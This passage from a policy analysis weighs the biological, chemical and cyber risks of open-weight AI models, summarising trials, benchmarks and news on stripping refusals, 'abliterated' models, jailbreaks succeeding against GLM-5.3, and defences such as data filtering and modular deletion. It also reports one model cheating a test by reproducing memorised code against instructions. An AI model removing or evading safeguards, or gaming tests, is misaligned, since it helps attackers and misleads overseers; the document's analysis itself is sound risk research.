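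The two safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon 3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so closed models did not do uniformly better. But Falcon's ranking applies only to the version its developer published, which anyone can alter.

The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, ran a less formal test in May 2026. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the newspaper's article as reprinted by The Irish Times, reports that a journalist used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded indoor space and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

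The newspaper does not report how many prompts it tried or how it scored the answers, so the test shows that removal is quick and easy but not how reliably the altered models comply. The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Those are his own figures, and downloads do not measure how many people use the models or how many of those users are dangerous. Some people presumably want an unrestricted model for writing fiction or because they dislike being lectured.

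Google called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it withholds models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither company claimed that refusals would last after release. Both rely on judging before release whether a model would be too dangerous without refusals. That judgement requires testing an altered version of the model, and Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported running such a test before release.

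### What might survive release

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge a model refuses to share is still in its weights. The more promising safeguards try to keep that knowledge out.

The simplest defence is to filter dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They contained little knowledge of the hazardous topics, performed normally on everything else, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,000 or 3,000 books. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says that filtering was more than ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added after training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many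 harmless documents.

Filtering harmful text out of training data has several weaknesses. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective, so how a developer does it seems to matter. Labelling harmful text at scale is expensive, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled material could give them a dangerous skill. Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtered models might be "naive" and fail to recognise when someone is using them maliciously. Cost may not deter attackers from fine-tuning a filtered model, since Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the specialised text could be harder, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that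 is.

The defences that developers add after training have done worse. Unlearning is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the model hard to alter. Its inventors often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and fluent. Part of the problem is that inventors choose which attacks to test and how to measure the results. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

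A newer idea is to let the model learn dangerous subjects but store them in parts that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a version called GRAM, which adds a small block to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology block but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the block. Deleting the block should leave a model much like one that was never trained on the virology text.

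They tested this on a model with 800 million weights and separate blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a block worked about as well as filtering, and the rest of the model performed nearly normally. Unlike filtering, this method yields many versions from one training run. A developer could publish the weights without the virology block and sell the full model to vetted laboratories. A developer that only wants to publish a safe version could use filtering instead.

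GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues measure what remains of a deleted skill as the share of normal training that would produce the same performance. With half the training data unlabelled, filtering left 85 per cent and GRAM left 60 per cent. Even 60 per cent is far from complete removal, although in small models much of this measure reflects general command of language.

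It is too early to rely on these results. The attacker in these tests had about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, while the attacker in *Deep Ignorance* had 600 times as many. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. Larger models separated kept and deleted skills better, but nobody knows whether this continues beyond the sizes tested, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Anthropic's chief executive has mentioned the work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

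All these methods are aimed at misuse, and they probably do much less about misalignment. Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best for whole technical fields and poorly for propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text. Misalignment is also a propensity, and there is no distinct body of text about it that developers could leave out. Developers also can't easily remove the skills that would make a misaligned agent hard to control, because customers want agents that can plan, program and operate computers. The methods help indirectly, since an agent trained without virology data is less able to make a virus, whether the goal is a user's or its own.

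### How a model can improve after release

A developer tests the version of a model it releases, but other people can make that model more capable afterwards. They can train it further, as Anysphere did to turn Kimi K2.5 into a specialised coding model. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a model on a few examples and letting it reason for longer raised its performance significantly above what standard tests had shown.

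Better tools, such as Auto-GPT, are another way, and they require no change to the weights. Tools can also undo some of the benefit of filtering. A model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model with knowledge of a field would be better at finding the right paper, as human experts are, but they know of no direct test of this.

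The main worry about misuse is that someone with the right data could restore a skill the developer left out. For loss of control, better agent software probably matters more, since it lets the same model work longer with less supervision. Closed models improve in these ways too, but their developers can test them again and add new restrictions.

The size of these gains is unclear, and Casper and colleagues describe them as poorly understood. They may not matter much while new open-weight models keep appearing every few months, because most people will switch to the newer model instead of improving the old one. They would matter more if releases stopped. If a government halted new open-weight models because it considered them too dangerous, the last generation would still be on people's hard drives, and anyone could go on improving it. A developer deciding whether to publish would therefore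 need to test the model with the best tools and fine-tuning available, and leave a margin for better ones that might come later.

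## How much open weights add to the risk of biological and chemical weapons

Open weights add to the risk of a biological attack only if capable models give real help to someone trying to make a weapon, safeguards would otherwise block that help, and some of the people who get it want to use it. For a catastrophe, the disease must also spread faster than vaccines and treatments can reach people. There is little doubt that anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, but the evidence on the other points is more mixed.

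### How much models help novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five tasks. Together the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no known disease. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

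The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without AI. That difference was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

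This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model afterwards, and estimated that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. A tenfold effect looks very unlikely for these participants and models.

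The ratio doesn't say how many more attacks to expect. If $n$ people seriously try, each has a chance $f$ of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by $u$, then the expected number of additional successes is

$$n \times f \times (u - 1)$$

If attackers made 100 attempts, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success without AI (both numbers are invented), a ratio of 1.4 would add 0.04 successful attacks and a ratio of 2.6 would add 0.16. If the chance were one in 100,000, AI would add a hundredth as many. The trial estimates $u$ for beginners doing particular tasks, but provides very little evidence about $n$ or $f$. Release adds less risk than the formula gives if attackers could have got the same help from a closed model or an older open-weight one.

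Models look much more useful in written tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites another trial in which novices with AI answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Both results can be true because knowing an answer is different from carrying out a procedure. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong answers on specialised design work, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

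The trial probably understates what a beginner could do with AI now, since the models have improved and people have had more practice with them. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, tested versions of GPT-5.5 before release. The later version outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's test of practical virology problems, although it got only 52 per cent of the questions right. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and the right materials, and let participants do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the steps.

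Developers have become more worried about their closed models. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models handle dangerous biology questions, Anthropic takes precautions with Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. Anthropic does not think the model has crossed its next threshold, which concerns helping experts make new weapons. OpenAI still classes GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

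These are judgements about what the companies can't rule out. They justify caution, but they don't show that a beginner with GPT-5.5 would do better in the lab than the participants in the 2025 trial did. Finding out would require a new trial.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, shortly after the Action Plan came out. Before the release, it tried to measure what the model could do if somebody removed its safeguards and trained it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers made the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

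They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it on biology and chemistry data and taught it to research its answers with a web browser. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

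The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally beat the other open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. In SecureBio's further tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of OpenAI's tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before the dangerous training.

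OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High capability level in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. These findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

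That conclusion seems reasonable for August 2025. The researchers gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably overstated its lead. They may have understated its absolute ability, since they used simple tools and fairly small datasets that later attackers could improve on. The margin below High was also fairly narrow. Although o3 was below High, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology.

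In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged the release of gpt-oss by its own framework and without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. This is a problem for any policy based on marginal risk, because the next developer could cite gpt-oss to argue that its own model added little risk. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend looking at absolute risk too.

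### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models may well have reached that level since. If they follow closed models by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates for general capability, one would have matched ChatGPT Agent by around November 2025. Even with a lag of a year, one would have matched it by July 2026. This is only an inference, since the lag in biology may differ. Testing this would require giving Kimi K3 or a similar model the same treatment that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

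SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports 2026 results on whether AI models refuse dangerous prompts. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and SecureBio tested them on 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all of the harmless prompts.

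A person who wants dangerous information from an open-weight model often doesn't have to remove any safeguards. If they do, they can look for a model that someone has already altered to stop it refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term for these, "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

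As with the stripped models in the counter-terrorism tests, the answers may be wrong, especially since many of the models that rarely refused were old or small. The security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6 and says the model then offered help with biological weapons, but that help may also be wrong.

SecureBio concludes that closed models' safeguards provide little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That follows if the open-weight models are capable enough. The gpt-oss method could test whether they are, but the refusal results don't measure capability.

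### People who have tried

Few groups without state backing have tried to kill people with germs, and most that tried did limited harm. *how to solve ai biosecurity* cites the Rajneeshee cult, which contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in September 1984. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had much more money, its own laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist had sent them, but he died before any trial and some experts doubt that he was responsible.

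This record suggests that attempts have been rare and unlikely to succeed. It is less reassuring about the future, because a capable model might make up for a lack of expertise. Aum had money but did not produce a working biological weapon. If its scientists were stuck on problems that a good adviser could have solved, a modern model might have helped them succeed.

Aum did succeed with a chemical weapon, killing 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so it harms only people who come into contact with what the attacker released. Open weights could therefore make chemical attacks more likely without adding much to the risk of a pandemic-scale catastrophe. There is also less evidence on chemical weapons. Wallace and colleagues used some chemistry data in training, but their tests were about biology, and SecureBio has not yet extended its refusal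 test to chemical weapons.

Developers of closed models can already see some of the people who ask for worrying help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of research that could support biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. These figures therefore count potentially concerning research rather than attempted attacks, and much of the work may have been meant for vaccines or treatments.

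When a closed model refuses a request, users can send it to a model with weaker safeguards. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and sent more permissive models any prompts that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities.

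The permissive models in this case were not necessarily open-weight, but an open-weight model would have served the same purpose. If the institute had run one on its own machines from the start, Anthropic would have had nothing to detect.

### Materials, skill and the speed of defence

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that attackers may have a strong advantage in biology. He argues that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he argues, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. He presents this as an open question that testing should settle.

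He is probably right that defence is slow once an outbreak starts. A software company can send a patch to every customer in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials and then manufactured. This weakens the July letter's claim that broad access to models helps defenders, because a model might design a vaccine faster but can't shorten every later step. Open weights have some value for legitimate scientists whose work closed models refuse to discuss. *BioTIER* finds little guidance on giving verified researchers special access, so most policies treat a virologist like any other member of the public.

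But defence can also start before an attack. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers, as the Action Plan recommends, and this doesn't depend on making a vaccine in time. Slow defence makes a successful attack worse, but the chance of success depends more on whether the need for materials and laboratory skill still stops most attackers.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical skill supposedly learned only by doing or from a teacher. One of the paper's examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Making explosives is quite different from growing a virus, but the novice trial by Hong and colleagues gives the argument some support. They had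 expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it seems to depend on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it.

Only nine of the 153 participants in the same trial completed all three central tasks, even though all were given a laboratory and materials and none had to hide their work. The need for tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier at each step than many assessments assume, but nearly everyone still fails to complete the whole series of steps. A model that helps people a little at each step could eventually enable more of them to finish, but the 2025 results do not show that this had happened.

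### Which attackers gain most from open weights

How much a model helps depends on what the attacker lacks. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that they describe potential attackers very differently. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", while Microsoft's distinguishes people with a general scientific education from those with doctorates. Nvidia publishes open weights, but its policy doesn't describe any particular kind of attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, have largely not disclosed this kind of information.

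The participants in the novice trial had almost no prior knowledge but had two months and an equipped laboratory, an unusual combination for a terrorist. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who was very good at training AI models and had plenty of money. Neither test covers a trained biologist with ordinary computing skills and a job at a laboratory.

| Attacker | Main obstacle | What open weights add |
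|---|---|---|
| Untrained individual | Laboratory skill and materials | Answers that closed models refuse, which the person may be unable to use |
| Trained individual or small team with laboratory access | Gaps outside their own speciality | Private help with work that would look suspicious to a closed developer |
| Well-funded group | Finding experts and keeping the project secret | Private help, and a model that the group can afford to train further |
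| State programme | Few technical obstacles | Use of capable models without depending on a foreign company |

Open-weight models probably provide the most help to trained people and small groups who have laboratory access but no state support, because they can recognize bad answers and test good ones. An untrained person gets more new information but is less able to act on it. States probably gain less because they can hire specialists and may be able to build their own models. But Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that it is imperative to deny capable models to state weapons researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. Publishing a model's weights would make it impossible to keep the model from those researchers.

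Closed models already help experts. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's refusals probably limit what novices can get from it, but that experienced people might still benefit from its advice on research direction. If so, open weights add less for experts than the table suggests, because an expert with a plausible research question can use ChatGPT. Open weights would mainly add secrecy and help with the few requests that a closed model refuses.

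Those additions are becoming more valuable as closed developers tighten their rules. According to Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research*, Anthropic's older safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, while its latest models restrict a wide range of biology with both peaceful and military uses. Experts who used to get help from Claude may now have a reason to switch to an open-weight model.

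American promotion of open-weight models adds to the risk of biological and chemical weapons mainly if it leads to the release of a model that is clearly better at biology than the Chinese models. OpenAI's gpt-oss was only slightly better on some tests.

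## How much open weights add to the risk of cyberattacks

Breaking into a company's network takes only a computer and an internet connection, while making a biological weapon takes a laboratory and special materials. A model running as an agent can also carry out much of a cyberattack itself. Attackers can recover from failure faster too. A ruined cell culture may set a weapon maker back weeks, but when an agent fails to break into one company, the attacker loses some computing time and can try another the same day.

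This affects the formula for additional successes, $n \times f \times (u - 1)$. For biological weapons, $n$ is roughly the number of people who seriously try, which is small. But one hacker can make thousands of attempts, so even a small increase in the success rate could add many successful attacks. Most of these would be ordinary crimes such as theft and extortion. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

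### How far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and gave each model five attempts at each task. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually call for an expert with more than ten years' experience.

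At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level, so the comparison at that level is rough.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its tools to get the most out of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation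 (CAISI) reached a similar result in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

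Kimi K3 did not repeat them, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The average for the leading closed models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

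| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

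*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the Kimi K3 results as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. Tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, have since made that harder to argue. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report Anthropic's own tests and conclude that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The leading closed models succeeded much more often in the joint test, presumably because the models and set-ups differed, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

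Anthropic has a commercial interest in such findings, but other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking yet and estimated that it was about four months behind. The security company Irregular found a larger gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

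Some of GLM-5.3's benchmark scores may also overstate its ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes other tests by Irregular in which the model reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, so a model could have learned something about them in training. The safest conclusion is that open-weight models are a few months behind on short technical tasks and probably further behind on long attacks.

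### Why developers can't easily leave hacking skill out

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI placed it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the comparison with Claude is incomplete because Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

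CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used well-known tricks for getting round refusals. It never refused on ten other tasks that involved building an exploit but stated no malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like these ten. An attacker can leave out the purpose, so these refusals probably stop only careless people.

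Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude. They also made an abliterated version, which Kumari reports could still do most of the model's normal tasks.

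Filtering the training data is less suited to preventing hacking than to preventing the misuse of biology, because security flaws are usually programming mistakes, and finding them takes much the same skills as debugging. A model that can't recognise unsafe code will also write more of it.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of its gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company called the model's new hacking skills "emergent", meaning that they appeared without being the direct aim. Axios reports that some of the training was specifically meant to improve such skills, which weakens the evidence that they were emergent. But even without that part, the training in programming would probably have made the model better at hacking.

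Roland and colleagues tested a modular method that let them delete a block for cybersecurity, but their model was far too small to mount an attack. Removing what a small model has read about security is easier than removing a skill that a large model has learned by solving thousands of programming problems. Even if the method worked on a large model, defenders would lose the skill too.

### What criminals have used so far

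The record of actual crime gives a different impression from the tests. Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, according to George Balston's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary published in September 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. His examples include a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. He also cites a Google report on criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was highly confident that AI had helped develop the exploit.

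The commentary gives no count, and the documented cases are a biased sample. OpenAI could find the scam network because the criminals were using ChatGPT rather than a model on their own machines. Suppose, using invented rates, that developers catch one in five criminal operations that use closed models, while investigators identify one in 100 that use open weights. A record of 100 closed-model cases and five open-weight cases would then imply 500 operations of each kind.

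Outsiders can observe some use of open weights. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of internet-accessible computers running open models, according to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. They warned that hackers could take over such machines and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation. But such a survey misses anyone who keeps a machine off the public internet, as a serious criminal group presumably would.

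Criminals' own conversations are better evidence, since they don't depend on what AI companies can monitor. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 per cent more often than any other model, according to a blog post by Transmit Security. Criminals may mention ChatGPT mostly because it is famous, and they may not use the models they discuss in attacks. Still, the finding suggests that their preference for closed models is at least partly real.

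Convenience and cost could explain why scammers would use ChatGPT rather than run an open-weight model themselves. RUSI estimates that the hardware to run a leading open-weight model from July 2026 costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or more than £30,000 a month to rent. Few scammers would pay that for messages that ChatGPT will write for a small subscription. They could instead pay a hosting company for each request to an open-weight model. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five of these companies, and none described a mandatory filter on every request and answer. The hosting company would have records of a criminal's use, but it may never look at them.

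So far, open weights have probably added little to cybercrime, because criminals could get most of the help they wanted from closed models. This may not last. The CrowdStrike figures come from a report on 2025, before any open-weight model was as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. A consultant says in GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test* that within days of that model's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking. As in biology, closed developers are also tightening their restrictions, which gives users a reason to switch to open-weight models.

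### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports the July letter's argument that defenders need capable open models. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused to help, so the company used open-weight models instead. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, which can look much like a request for help with an attack. An open-weight model also lets the victim keep its records on its own machines.

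Other defenders have found open-weight models good enough for this kind of work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who want one nearly as good as the best closed models.

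Defenders can also lose access to closed models at short notice. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after the company launched Fable. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. A defender who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 could not have lost access to it this way.

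These are good reasons for defenders to have some capable open-weight model, but weaker reasons for publishing one that is better at attack than anything now available. Hugging Face already had open-weight models it could use, and closed developers could solve its problem by giving verified investigators versions that don't refuse. Anthropic did something similar when it initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, whereas an open release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. The selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before, according to Fasano and colleagues, malicious actors had similarly capable models.

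A drawback of staged access is that the developer chooses which defenders get the model, and it is likely to include large software companies but not small hospitals. A hospital benefits indirectly when its suppliers fix their products, but it gets no help with its own software or with settings its staff got wrong. A hospital without a security team probably won't use an open-weight model to look for these mistakes either, while an attacker can use one to look for them in thousands of organisations.

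Finding flaws also creates a lot of work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a paper on another benchmark, CyberGym, in which models made programs crash 759 times. People checked the crashes by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. Attackers have to sort through false leads too, but they can stop when they find one flaw that works, while defenders have to fix all the important ones, test the repairs and persuade customers to install them.

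Better models can help with much of this, so in the long run they may well benefit defenders more than attackers. New software could have fewer flaws if developers checked it with such models before selling it. The dangerous period comes just after a capability becomes public, when old software still has many flaws that the models can find. A lead time of four to seven months gives defenders with access to the best closed models a chance to fix the worst flaws first. That lead would disappear if an American company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, and under the reported exemption it could do so without a government review.

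Wider adoption also gives attackers more agents to hijack through prompt injection, but open-weight models are getting better at resisting this. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept trying new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models. A small firm may therefore be safer with a recent open-weight model than with an old one, but somewhat less safe than with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

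### From costly crime to catastrophe

The most direct way for cyberattacks to become catastrophic is through the number of simultaneous victims. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack in one run out of ten. If an attacker had the same chance against each of 22 equally weak companies, the chance of getting into at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$$

AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. Real companies would be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and gave the models access to the network from the start. But even if only one in 1,000 attempts succeeded, an attacker could expect to spend about $46,000 per break-in, which a ransom payment could easily cover.

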